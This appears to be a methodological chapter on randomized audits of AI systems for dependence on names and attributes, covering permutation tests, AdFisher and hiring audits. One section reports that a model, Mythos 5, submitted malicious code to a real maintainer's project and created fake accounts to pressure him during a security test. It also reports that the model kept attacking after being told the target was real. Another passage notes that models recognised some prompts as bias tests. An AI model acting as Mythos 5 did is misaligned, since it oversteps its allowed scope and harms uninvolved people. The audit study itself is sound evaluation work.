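The units in a website experiment are obvious, because customers are separate people, but an auditor has to choose them. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, had to do this when they tested how Google used information about visitors to select advertisements. Treating Google as the unit would have given them a sample of one. At the other extreme, they could have counted every advertisement separately. They chose browser instances, each with its own cookies and cache, because Google tracks people and each instance could stand in for one person.

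If an AI system keeps no memory between calls, the unit can be a single call. If a chatbot remembers earlier messages in a conversation, the unit has to be the whole conversation, since a name given in the first message may affect every later reply. If it also keeps memories between conversations, the unit is the account.

The audit covers everything between the query and the reply. Tschantz and colleagues point out that a visitor's data could affect Google's advertisements indirectly, for example if Google passes the data to an advertiser who then changes what it sends back. A CV scorer may likewise combine a language model with hidden instructions, a filter and a database, and the test can't show which of them responds to the name. The auditor should therefore query the product as real clients do. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) write in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that "an audit certifies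 the interface and wording it tests".

### Whose errors does the test compare?

The deployed system reads a CV and returns a score. The auditor then trains two other models to predict that score. $M_1$ uses the gender of the name and the rest of the CV, while $M_0$ uses only the rest of the CV. The test uses the cross-validation errors of $M_0$ and $M_1$, which measure how far their predictions are from the system's scores, not how accurate those scores are.

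Suppose a scorer gives 8 to every CV with a woman's name and 5 to every CV with a man's name. It is useless for choosing staff, but $M_1$ predicts its scores perfectly. If half the CVs have women's names, $M_0$ can do no better than predict about 6.5 for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of about 2.25. Since $M_1$'s error is zero, the error difference is also about 2.25. If another scorer rates every applicant correctly and ignores names, $M_0$ and $M_1$ may both predict its scores badly, and the real names will help $M_1$ no more than re-drawn ones do.

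The auditor therefore doesn't need to know who would have done the job well. But because the test doesn't use that information, it can't show whether the system makes more mistakes about women than about men.

$M_0$ and $M_1$ can be much simpler than the system they predict. An auditor can test a large language model using a random forest that takes a dozen facts from each CV, such as years of experience and the job applied for, because the test is valid even if the forest predicts poorly.

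A bad choice of $X$ can cause a more serious problem. The auditor has to compute $X$ from the CV before adding the name. Suppose the auditor instead uses an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) of the whole prompt, including the name, as $X$. The embedding already contains the real labels, but not the re-drawn ones. If the names have no effect on the scores, $M_1$ gets the same useless input twice when it trains on the real labels, and two different useless inputs when it trains on re-drawn ones. Useless inputs tend to make predictions worse, so the real labels will tend to give a lower error than the re-drawn ones, and the test will reject too often.

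### A protocol

Suppose the auditor has 400 CVs without names. The audit could go as follows:

1. Choose the audit unit. Here it is one call, in a fresh session, with one CV.
2. Fix the assignment design. For example, exactly 200 of the 400 CVs will get a woman's name, and every choice of 200 is equally likely. Match each CV in advance with one woman's name and one man's name, so that the draw only decides which of the two goes on it.
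3. Write down the scoring rule, the folds, the two prediction models with their settings, the number of re-draws and the threshold for rejection.
4. Draw the labels at random. Draw the order of the calls separately.
5. Send the calls and record every output, including refusals.
6. Score the outputs without showing the labels to whoever or whatever does the scoring.
7. Compute the error difference, re-draw the labels by the rule from step 2, compute the error difference again for each new list, and calculate the p-value.

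Writing down the plan before collecting data prevents the auditor from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before they sent 40,726 requests to five models, and reported later analyses separately.

Making the calls in random order keeps a change in the system, such as the model update at noon in the earlier example, from being mistaken for an effect of the names. Tschantz and colleagues raise this concern about a study by Latanya Sweeney, who searched for names on Google over a month and found that Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements with the word "arrest". She did not describe how she assigned names to searches, and Google's behaviour may have changed during the month. The groups must also differ only in the names. In Tschantz and colleagues' example of a drug trial on mice, a scientist who handles the treated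 mice more often can't tell the effect of the drug from the effect of the handling. An auditor would make the same mistake by sending the women's names from a different server.

The auditor also has to assign names to CVs at random. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran some of the hiring requests with reworded instructions, the Black names were on weaker applications, with an average baseline score of 2.96 compared with 3.39. Those names appeared to do 0.32 points worse, but the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

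The analysis needs to include refusals because a system could refuse to score women more often than men. Dropping refusals would hide this effect, although it would not cause false positives, since under the sharp null refusals don't depend on the name. The auditor can run the test on a yes-or-no output that records whether the system refused.

The last step of the protocol requires no new queries, because the auditor uses the same 400 outputs with every re-drawn list of labels. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, chose permutations for their own test because calls to the model are usually the largest cost. The audit takes 400 calls whether the auditor re-draws the labels 199 or 9,999 times. More re-draws only require the auditor to train $M_1$ more times, on their own computer.

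An auditor can check the whole pipeline by planting an effect in the data. The auditor copies the data, adds half a point to every score under a woman's name, and sees whether the test rejects the null hypothesis. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their medical triage data. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, although the confidence interval for the smaller one included zero.

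### When one pair of outputs is enough

If a system always returns the same output for the same input and keeps no record of earlier calls, the auditor doesn't need a statistical test, because the scores don't vary by chance. The auditor can send one CV twice and change only the name. If the scores are 7 and 8, the name changed the score and the sharp null is false.

Tschantz and colleagues express this with a definition from computer security. A deterministic system has *noninterference* if any two sequences of inputs that differ only in the sensitive information produce the same visible outputs. One pair of sequences that produces different outputs is enough to refute it. If the system's outputs are random, the definition requires both sequences to produce the same probability distribution of outputs, which a single pair of outputs can't refute.

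The result covers only one CV and two names. Equal scores would not confirm the sharp null, since the name might matter on another CV.

An auditor also can't easily verify from outside that a system is deterministic and has no memory. Tschantz and colleagues prove that, for a system the auditor can't reset, no method based only on inputs and outputs can establish a dependence with certainty, because a system that ignores its inputs could have produced the same outputs. For instance, a system might return 7 on its first call and 8 on its second, whatever CVs it receives. Random assignment makes such coincidences improbable.

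An auditor who runs a copy of the model on a private computer, with a fixed random seed, may be able to meet both conditions. This is much harder with a commercial service. Many services let the user set the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing each word. A temperature of zero should make the model always choose the most likely word, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that "Temperature 0 is not determinism", and two of the services they used added randomness that they could not control.

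If the outputs are random, the auditor can still study a single CV by sending it many times under each name. Rauba and colleagues designed their test for this situation. They collect $k$ replies to the original prompt and $k$ to the altered one, and measure how similar the replies are in meaning. They then compare the similarities among the original replies with those between original and altered replies. To get a p-value, they shuffle all $2k$ replies between the two prompts and repeat the comparison. They shuffle the replies rather than the similarities because two similarities that involve the same reply are correlated.

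Their test applies to one prompt, whereas the error difference uses many CVs at once, so it can detect effects that vary between kinds of job.

### Swapping names within pairs

Many audits send every CV under both a woman's name and a man's name. Suppose the auditor does this with six CVs, using a separate call for each version, and tosses a coin for each CV to decide which name goes first. If the names have no effect, each pair of scores was just as likely with the names swapped. The auditor therefore re-draws the labels by swapping them within pairs, which gives $2^6 = 64$ possible labellings.

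Suppose the auditor predicted that women's names would score higher, and they do in all six pairs. Of the 64 labellings, only the real one gives that result, so the one-sided p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. The two-sided p-value, which also counts the labelling with every pair swapped, is 2/64, or about 0.031. Swapping the labels of a pair with equal scores changes nothing, so if five pairs differ in the predicted direction and the sixth is a tie, two labellings give the observed result and the one-sided p-value is 2/64.

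The auditor must shuffle labels only within each pair. Say the six CVs score 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 under women's names, and each scores one point less under a man's name. If the auditor shuffled all twelve labels freely, there would be 924 labellings, and in 210 of them the scores labelled as women's would add up to at least the real total of 39. The p-value would be 0.23 instead of 0.016. Free shuffling hides the effect because scores differ much more between CVs than between the two versions of each CV. It also includes labellings that the design could never have produced, such as one where both versions of a CV have a woman's name.

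The error difference can use the pairs too. Before training $M_0$ and $M_1$, the auditor subtracts from each score the average of its pair. This removes the differences between CVs, and the test stays valid because swapping the labels within a pair doesn't change its average. In the example, all the women's versions become +0.5 and all the men's versions −0.5. With one pair in each fold, a model that predicts the average for each gender makes no errors. It would also make none if every pair were swapped, so the p-value is 2/64.

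Guo and colleagues suggest a variant that tests for a difference in a particular direction and also works without pairs. The auditor trains $M_0$ to predict the scores from the CVs alone and subtracts its predictions from the real scores. The auditor then runs an ordinary randomization test on the residuals, for instance on the difference between their averages for women's and men's names. $M_0$ has to be trained only once.

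The two versions of a CV should not appear in the same prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their models to rank four copies of one application under names associated with four racial groups. The models declared a tie every time, as they did when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so an auditor can't infer anything about race from the ties. When the researchers asked the models in a separate session what such a request was for, 89 percent of the answers described a test for fairness or bias. When the applications differed in quality, which made the comparison less obvious, 2 percent did. In the rankings of these varied applications, candidates gained 0.11 positions on average from being first on the list. An auditor who has a system rank candidates should therefore randomise their positions as well as their names.

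### When the output is text

Many systems return text, but squared error requires numbers. The auditor can record whether the system refused, count the words, note which option it recommended, or have a person or another model rate the reply. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) describes an earlier proposal for a "codebook", a function that reduces each text to a few numbers. The auditor can also convert each reply to an embedding, have $M_0$ and $M_1$ predict every number in it, and add up the squared errors. The proof of validity doesn't require the output to be a single number.

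Such a test can only detect differences that show up in the scores, which is sometimes an advantage. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which are different texts with the same meaning. A score based on meaning should treat them as equal. But a test that finds no effect on word count does not show whether the advice changed.

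Scoring can introduce an effect that the audited system doesn't have. If the scorer can see the attribute, it may rate the same reply differently for women and men. LLM judges (language models that grade texts) are a particular risk. In a preliminary run for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a judge scored identical documents 0.239 lower when the filename attributed them to an LLM than when it attributed them to a human (p = 0.0003). One of the study's planned tests is whether an Asian-sounding name in the filename lowers the score. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) similarly adds irrelevant information, such as the author's gender or ethnicity, to texts that LLM judges assess, to see whether their verdicts change.

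Before scoring, the auditor should remove the labels from filenames and prompts and replace any name in the reply with a neutral placeholder. Otherwise the scorer can tell from "Dear Emma" which group the reply belongs to. Pronouns and gendered job titles may need the same treatment.

An auditor can have a language model read some of the replies from both groups and describe how they differ, then test that difference on the remaining replies. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) developed a method for doing this in randomised trials in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*. They stress that the analyst must split the sample in this way, because otherwise the model could pick out a chance difference and the test would confirm it on the same data. They also call for people to label texts by hand before anyone makes claims about what the difference is.

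### Predicting the attribute from the output

The auditor can avoid choosing a score for the replies by predicting the user's gender from them instead. If the system's replies don't depend on gender, nobody should be able to guess it from a reply better than chance. *Machine-Learning Tests for Effects on Multiple Outcomes* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Spiess, 2019) turns this idea into a permutation test for trials with many outcomes, such as a study of health insurance that records dozens of illnesses and habits. Testing each outcome separately requires a correction that makes every effect harder to detect, so the paper uses all the outcomes together to predict who got the treatment, which requires only one test.

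In an audit, a classifier (a model that predicts categories) reads reply $Y_i$ and returns a probability $\hat{A}_i$ that the user had a woman's name. With $A_i = 1$ for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{A}_i - A_i)^2,$$

where each $\hat{A}_i$ comes from a classifier that did not train on reply $i$. The auditor shuffles the labels, retrains the classifiers and computes the loss again, many times over. The p-value is the share of labellings, counting the real one, whose loss is no larger than the real loss. As with the error difference, this is valid for any sample size and any type of classifier. If the auditor assigned the attribute by account, whole accounts have to move together, both in the folds and in the shuffles.

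Ludwig and colleagues also describe a version that takes less computation. The analyst trains one classifier on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and shuffles only the labels in that second part. The classifier doesn't need retraining because it never used those labels. Like other forms of sample splitting, this version reduces the test's power.

Their simulations compared the reversed test with a standard test for differences in averages, using samples of 100 people with two outcomes and a 5 percent threshold. When the treatment increased the spread of both outcomes by half but left the averages unchanged, the reversed test rejected the null hypothesis in 42.4 percent of samples and the standard test in 5.5 percent. When the treatment raised both averages by half a standard deviation but left the spread unchanged, the reversed test rejected it in 79.3 percent and the standard test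 in 90.0 percent.

Two audits of language models as library assistants, *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) and *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), applied the same idea by using classifiers to predict library users' sex, and their race or ethnicity, from the model's replies. Both used t-tests rather than permutations to compare the classifiers' average accuracy with chance, which is 50 percent for sex and 16.7 percent for the six categories of race or ethnicity. If the accuracies come from cross-validation, these t-tests have the flaw that Zeng and colleagues documented. Shuffling the labels and retraining the classifiers would avoid it.

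The 2025 audit used several types of classifier, on the reasoning that at least one should beat chance if the model is biased. But using more classifiers also makes it more likely that one beats chance by luck, so a permutation test would have to repeat the search for the best classifier on every shuffled list.

When a classifier succeeds, the auditor still has to find out which differences between the replies it used. If the replies repeat the user's name, the classifier may have learned only to recognise names, so the auditor should remove them before training. The 2026 audit identified the words that best separated the groups, to judge whether the differences were a problem. The auditor can also start by reading the replies classified with the most confidence. AdFisher, which audits Google's advertisements and is described in the next section, also uses a classifier.

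### Edits that change more than the attribute

When a test with randomly assigned names rejects the sharp null, the auditor can conclude that the names affected the output. Attributing the effect to gender requires further evidence, because changing a name changes other things too.

*AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) explains why no edit can fully isolate one feature. It covers experiments that show people texts or images to learn the effect of a single feature, such as profanity. A given text either contains profanity or doesn't, so no one can observe the same text both ways. The experimenter has to compare different texts, and an AI tool that adds swear words to a sentence may also change its tone or topic.

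Their remedy is to choose the source texts so that such side effects cancel out. Let $T_1(X)$ be text $X$ after an edit that puts the feature in, and $T_0(X)$ the text after an edit that takes it out. Let $\phi$ convert a text to a list of other characteristics, such as an embedding. The imbalance is

$$\big\lVert E[\phi(T_1(X)) - \phi(T_0(X))] \big\rVert_2,$$

the distance between the average characteristics of the two sets of edited texts. The method gives some source texts a higher chance of selection than others, to make this distance small. An auditor could select CVs in the same way, with the deployed system in place of the human readers. But the selected CVs may then be less typical of those that the system receives, which is the trade-off that Ben-Michael and Branson's method is meant to manage.

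Replacing a name is a smaller edit than rewriting a sentence, but it can have side effects too. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested favoured names associated with women, older people and white people, as well as popular names. An auditor who compares common women's names with rare men's names could therefore mistake a preference for popular names for a preference for women. In an audit set in Chile, *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) used ten names per gender that don't suggest a particular social class, so that class wouldn't interfere in the same way.

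The rest of the CV can also contradict the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research on nine models in which the prose of CVs still revealed applicants' identity after identifying details were removed. If an auditor puts a man's name on a CV written by a woman, the system may receive conflicting clues, and the measured effect of the name may be smaller than the effect of gender on real applicants.

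The largest comparison of cues is by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. They indicated the user's race or gender by a first name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, and for race, also by dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic for race, and eight for gender, at least two cues showed bias in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the bias 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender.

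An edit can bring in unwanted changes, as happened in a test of dialect. Tonneau and colleagues used an AI model to translate prompts into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the results. The translation also lowered the prompts' reading level, which predicted the models' answers in all nine cases. One model, OLMo-2, never guessed from the dialect that the user was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two models, so the effect in OLMo-2 may have had little to do with race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues, checking what else each one changes, and reporting each cue's results separately.

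An auditor can also swap names within the same group, for example one man's name for another. If the test also rejects for these swaps, the system is responding to something about the names other than gender. A single unusual name can make the test reject if it appears on many CVs, so a later section covers treating each name, rather than each call, as the audit unit.

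## What have audits with randomly assigned attributes found?

No published audit of an AI system appears to have used the error difference. The closest precedent is *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015), in which a program called AdFisher tried to guess a browser's gender setting from the advertisements Google showed that browser. Recent audits of language models have also varied names, races and other attributes, but most tested for differences in averages.

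### AdFisher

Google's Ad Settings page showed users what Google had inferred about them, such as gender and interests, and let them change it. To test whether the gender setting affected ads, AdFisher opened Firefox browsers with no history or cookies and set half to female and half to male. Each browser then visited 100 popular employment websites, to simulate an interest in jobs, and collected text ads from the *Times of India* website.

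The researchers could run only ten browsers at once, and Google's advertisements change over time. So they ran 100 blocks of ten, and in each block they chose five browsers at random to be female. The analysis had four steps:

1. For each browser, count how many times each advertisement appeared.
2. Train a classifier on the counts from 900 browsers, to predict whether a browser's setting was female or male.
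3. Use it to predict the settings of the other 100 browsers. The test statistic is the number of correct predictions.
4. Shuffle the labels of those 100 browsers, only within blocks, and count the correct predictions again. Repeat this a million times.

The classifier was right about 93 of the 100 browsers, and none of the million shuffles did as well. The p-value of 0.0000053 implies this, because Datta and colleagues report the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval for each p-value. If no shuffle in a million matches the real result, that upper end is

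$$1 - 0.005^{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000053.$$

This precaution rules out a p-value of zero, as does counting the real labelling among the shuffles. The p-value was 0.0000265 after correction for the five gender experiments.

The classifier's strongest signs of a male browser were two advertisements for the same career-coaching service, which promoted executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to male browsers and 318 times to female ones.

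The other four gender experiments were inconclusive:

| Month and news site | Websites visited first | Accuracy | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, *Times of India* | Employment | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| July, *Guardian* | Employment | 57% | 0.12 |
| July, *Times of India* | Employment and ten most popular US sites | 56% | 0.14 |
| July, *Times of India* | Employment | 55% | 0.20 |
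| May, *Times of India* | None | 48% | 0.77 |

In AdFisher's experiments on other settings, a classifier needed about 60 percent accuracy to reach significance. An accuracy of 59 percent gave p-values slightly above 0.05, and 60 percent gave one slightly below.

The significant result in May depended heavily on one advertisement. It reached 402 of the 500 male browsers and 60 of the 500 female ones, so guessing "male" for every browser that saw it and "female" for the rest would have been right 84 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the two coaching advertisements appeared only 48 times in total, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male browsers, but only 15 browsers saw them, so the same rule would have been right 51.5 percent of the time. The drop in these advertisements doesn't explain the result of the May experiment without employment websites. In that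 experiment, Google perhaps had no reason to show job advertisements to anyone.

Datta and colleagues suggest that a longer July experiment with more blocks might have succeeded. A narrower test might have succeeded without more data. Based on the May result, they could have decided in advance to count only how many male and female browsers saw the coaching advertisement in July. If the setting had no effect, the chance that all 15 browsers that saw it would be male is at most $1/2^{15}$, or about 0.00003.

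Their experiments on dating show the same advantage of a narrow test. In July, browsers visited two dating websites, and then half of them removed dating from their interests on the settings page. With 90 blocks, the classifier was 59 percent accurate (p = 0.070). In a separate run with only ten blocks, the researchers counted advertisements that contained "dating", "romance" or "relationship". Browsers that had removed the interest received 34, and those that had kept it received 109 (p = 0.0076 before correction).

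AdFisher also detected effects of variables other than gender. In one experiment, half of the browsers visited websites about substance abuse while the other half waited. The classifier then distinguished the groups with 81 percent accuracy. Google had shown advertisements for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times to the first group and never to the second, although the settings page listed no interests for any browser. Datta and colleagues suspect that the centre was advertising to people who had visited its website, but they could see only the advertisements, not who had chosen them.

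### Predicting gender from the output, or the output from gender

AdFisher's classifier predicts the attribute from the output, whereas $M_0$ and $M_1$ predict the output.

Predicting the attribute suits advertisements because each browser's output is a long list of counts. The browsers in the May experiment saw more than 500 different advertisements. To use the error difference, the auditor would have to predict every count and add up the squared errors. That total would depend mostly on the advertisements whose counts vary most, whether or not gender affects them, whereas a classifier that predicts gender can learn to ignore advertisements whose counts vary for other reasons.

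The error difference suits CV scores better than a classifier does. AdFisher's browsers started out almost identical, so there were no other inputs to take into account, but CVs differ greatly. Suppose a system adds half a point to CVs with women's names, and its scores otherwise range from 3 to 9 depending on experience. A classifier given only a score of 6 can hardly predict the applicant's gender. $M_0$ and $M_1$ take experience as an input, so they can account for most of the variation, which makes the half point easier to detect. A classifier could also be given the rest of the CV, but it would have to learn which scores are unusually high for the applicant's experience.

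The two tests also differ in how much of the data contributes directly to the p-value. Like the less computationally intensive version of the test by Ludwig and colleagues, AdFisher shuffled only the labels that its classifier had never used, so only 100 of the 1,000 browsers contributed directly. In July, when 15 browsers in the whole experiment saw the coaching advertisement, a test set of 100 would on average have included one or two of them. The error difference uses predictions for every unit, but computing it for a million re-drawn lists with ten folds would require ten million fits.

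### Names in hiring audits

Audits that vary the names in prompts to language models have reached conflicting conclusions. The literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an audit across 42 prompt templates in which models gave worse advice about people whose names suggested they were women or from racial minorities. In another, with over 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. The studies used different models, names and tasks, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

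Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared fourteen models on the same task. They created pairs of fictitious candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They sent each profile separately and asked for a yes or no on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for 6,006 real job postings, in 48,048 calls.

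GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. A field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points at 108 large American companies. Of the thirteen newer models, none significantly favoured White names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results would not remain significant after a correction for testing fourteen models.

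Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both candidates got the same answer. It asks whether the remaining pairs favour one group more often than the other. These are the counts for four of the models:

| Model | Yes only to the White name | Yes only to the Black name | Pairs with different answers | Gap in points (White minus Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
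| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |

A randomization test of the gap would have given much the same results, because with so many pairs, swapping the names within each pair and recalculating the gap is nearly equivalent to McNemar's test. Each job posting appeared in four pairs, so Gao and colleagues had to correct for similar answers within a posting. A randomization test holds the answers fixed, so it wouldn't have needed this correction as long as the names were randomly assigned to the two calls separately in each pair.

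Using the error difference as the test statistic could have changed the conclusion about the last two models in the table. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. If GPT-5.4-mini preferred White names for some jobs and Black names for others, $M_1$ could use the name and job title together to predict its answers, and a test based on the error difference could reject the sharp null where McNemar's test did not.

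The differences could also be noise, because identical calls to a commercial service can return different answers even at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. If the answers were deterministic, any one of the 1,775 pairs with different answers would refute the sharp null for GPT-5.4-mini. They could have checked for noise by sending some of the profiles twice under the same name and counting how often the answers changed.

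Yes-or-no answers can also hide a dependence. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes a model called Jev whose decisions passed a bias audit even though the probabilities behind them showed a leaning. If a system reveals the probability of a yes, the auditor can use that as the output instead of the yes-or-no answer.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether an earlier finding about charitable aid also held in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the earlier study, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. In each domain, Vohra and Ravikiran put 12 profiles under 40 names and fitted regressions that gave every profile and name its own baseline. The reversal didn't appear, and all 36 planned comparisons were non-significant. When the models rated applications from 1 to 5, Black names scored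 0.047 points higher than White ones, which was about half the advantage in the charity study and not significant after correction.

A randomization test would be hard to run on these ratings because every profile appeared under every name, so there is no random draw to repeat. The auditor could instead shuffle the races among the names. There were five names for each combination of race and gender, so if men's and women's names stay separate, there are 252 × 252, or 63,504, ways to relabel the Black and White names. That number depends on how many names the researchers used, not on how many requests they sent. Since nobody randomly assigned races to names, the test would have to assume that the names are otherwise interchangeable.

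The error difference also couldn't have replaced Vohra and Ravikiran's equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. Their data ruled out a rating advantage above 0.084 points, and therefore the charity study's 0.090 points. A randomization test that fails to reject the null hypothesis doesn't, by itself, set such a limit.

### Audits that shuffled the labels

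A few recent audits of generative AI have used permutation tests, but with statistics other than cross-validation error. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) examines whether image generators draw objects differently when a prompt mentions a demographic group. It covers five models, eight objects and nine groups, or 360 combinations. For each combination, the statistic measures how much the objects' features differ between images from neutral prompts and images from prompts that mention the group. The researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and found that 269 of the 360 results were significant at the 1 percent level, compared with about four expected by chance. GPT Image-1 had significant results in 70 of its 72 combinations, and SDXL in 18.

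Because this statistic compares distributions, it can detect changes that leave the average the same. It compares one feature at a time and averages the results, so it would miss a change that affected only how features combine. A classifier that predicts the group from all the features together, like AdFisher's, could detect such a change. With the error difference, the auditor could include all eight objects in one test per model, using the type of object as $X$. That might reveal an influence that is too weak to detect in any single object but recurs across several.

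*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) uses 10,000 shuffles to test whether models make people in the same demographic group seem more alike than expected by chance. It tests seven models on six attributes, and the results for five models remain significant after correcting for all 42 tests. Neither these tests nor the one by Rauba and colleagues compares the errors of two prediction models.

### Telling a model that its target is real

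The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied a variable that is not a protected attribute. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person. AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm had resulted.

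Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. They wanted to know whether the model would stop if it had better information about its target. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers prepared 16 clarifications for this summary, indicating in various ways that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise. They included 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications, chosen at random, and did 25 runs at each of these nine levels.

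Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and its attack rate did not change as the number of clarifications increased. However, 25 runs are too few to show that the attacks did not depend on the clarifications. If the true attack rate with all 16 clarifications were 89 percent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of an attack in every run.

Suppose the model also attacked in all 25 runs without clarifications. All 50 outputs would then be the same, so every shuffle would give the same statistic and the p-value would be 1. A one-sided permutation test would reject at the 5 percent threshold only if at least five of the 25 runs with clarifications had ended without an attack. Four would give a p-value of 0.055. If the clarifications reduced the attack rate from 100 to 90 percent, this comparison would miss the effect about nine times in ten. A test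 that used all 225 runs would be more sensitive.

The experiment was large enough to detect a big effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Comparing this with 25 attacks in 25 runs gives a one-sided permutation p-value of about 3 in 100 billion.

The experiment found no effect of the clarifications on the model's attacks, but they did affect its answers when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly about the situation. After about four clarifications, its answer was usually that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

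A more detailed measure of the attacks might have revealed an effect. The researchers sorted the runs into five categories of behaviour, then merged these into "attack" and "no attack", counting preparation as an attack. If the clarifications had made the model stop at preparation in runs where it would otherwise have gone further, the merged measure would not have shown it. An auditor could score each run by how far the attack went and give $M_1$ a list of the clarifications in the summary. The error difference could then reflect an effect of one clarification or of several in combination. The re-drawn lists would have to follow the researchers' rule of combining only compatible clarifications.

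## What if the attribute was recorded and not assigned?

Sometimes an auditor has only a log, such as a year's CVs and scores that a regulator obtained from a vendor that has since retired the system. Each record includes the applicant's gender or age, but nobody assigned these at random. The auditor can still shuffle the labels and compute a p-value, but Theorem 1 doesn't cover that p-value, because its proof assumes that the experimenter assigned the attribute at random. Ritzwoller and colleagues warn that if the null hypothesis doesn't imply that shuffled data have the same distribution as real data, a randomization test may give too many false positives even in large samples.

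### What free shuffling tests

In the invented logs from the first section, the scorer ignores gender, but 60 of the 100 men and only 30 of the 100 women have the ten years' experience that earns an 8 instead of a 5. Suppose $M_0$ predicts the average score for everyone and $M_1$ predicts the average for the applicant's gender. With one applicant per fold, the mean squared error is 2.25 for $M_0$ and 2.07 for $M_1$. If the auditor shuffles the genders freely, only about 3 shuffles in 100,000 give $M_1$ an error that low, so the test rejects the null hypothesis.

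That result is correct as a test of association if the records are otherwise exchangeable. But the auditor can't conclude from it that the scorer uses gender.

The auditor could add experience to both models. Free shuffling then tests whether

$$A \perp (X, Y),$$

meaning that gender is independent of the other inputs and the score taken together. Shuffling the genders breaks their link with experience as well as any link with the score. The hypothesis of interest is

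$$Y \perp A \mid X,$$

which says that gender and score are unrelated among applicants whose other inputs are the same. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

In these logs the difference does no harm, because a model with data on who has ten years' experience predicts every score perfectly, whatever the labels. It matters when models are less accurate. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated an input that had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with three inputs that did. Some of their forests used it for the first split of a tree more often than they used inputs with a strong effect but no such correlation. If a forest uses gender as a stand-in for experience like this, the real labels can improve its predictions in a way that shuffled labels can't.

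In *The Holdout Randomization Test*, Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) simulated datasets with 500 correlated inputs, 40 of which affected the outcome. They tested each input by how much it helped a neural network predict held-out data. They wanted at most 10 percent of the inputs they flagged to be irrelevant, but with free shuffling nearly 80 percent were.

### A system that never sees the attribute

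An auditor can be misled even with a perfect prediction model if their record of the other inputs is inexact. Suppose a system scores CVs on experience and never receives anyone's age. Let $X$ be an applicant's true experience, scaled to have variance 1, and let its correlation with age, $A$, be 0.6. The score is $X$ plus random noise. The auditor knows only a rough figure, $W$, which equals $X$ plus an error of variance 1, perhaps because the program that extracts job dates from the CVs misses some of them. All these quantities are normally distributed.

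$M_0$ predicts the score from $W$. The part of its squared error that comes from not knowing $X$ is at best

$$\operatorname{Var}(X \mid W) = \frac{1 \times 1}{1 + 1} = 0.50.$$

$M_1$ also knows the applicant's age. Age alone would reduce the variance of $X$ from 1 to $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, and combining it with $W$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(X \mid W, A) = \frac{0.64 \times 1}{0.64 + 1} \approx 0.39.$$

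The system's own noise adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels in the error difference.

| What the model knows | Squared error from not knowing $X$ |
|---|---|
| Rough experience | 0.50 |
| Rough experience and real age | 0.39 |
| Rough experience and shuffled age | 0.50 |

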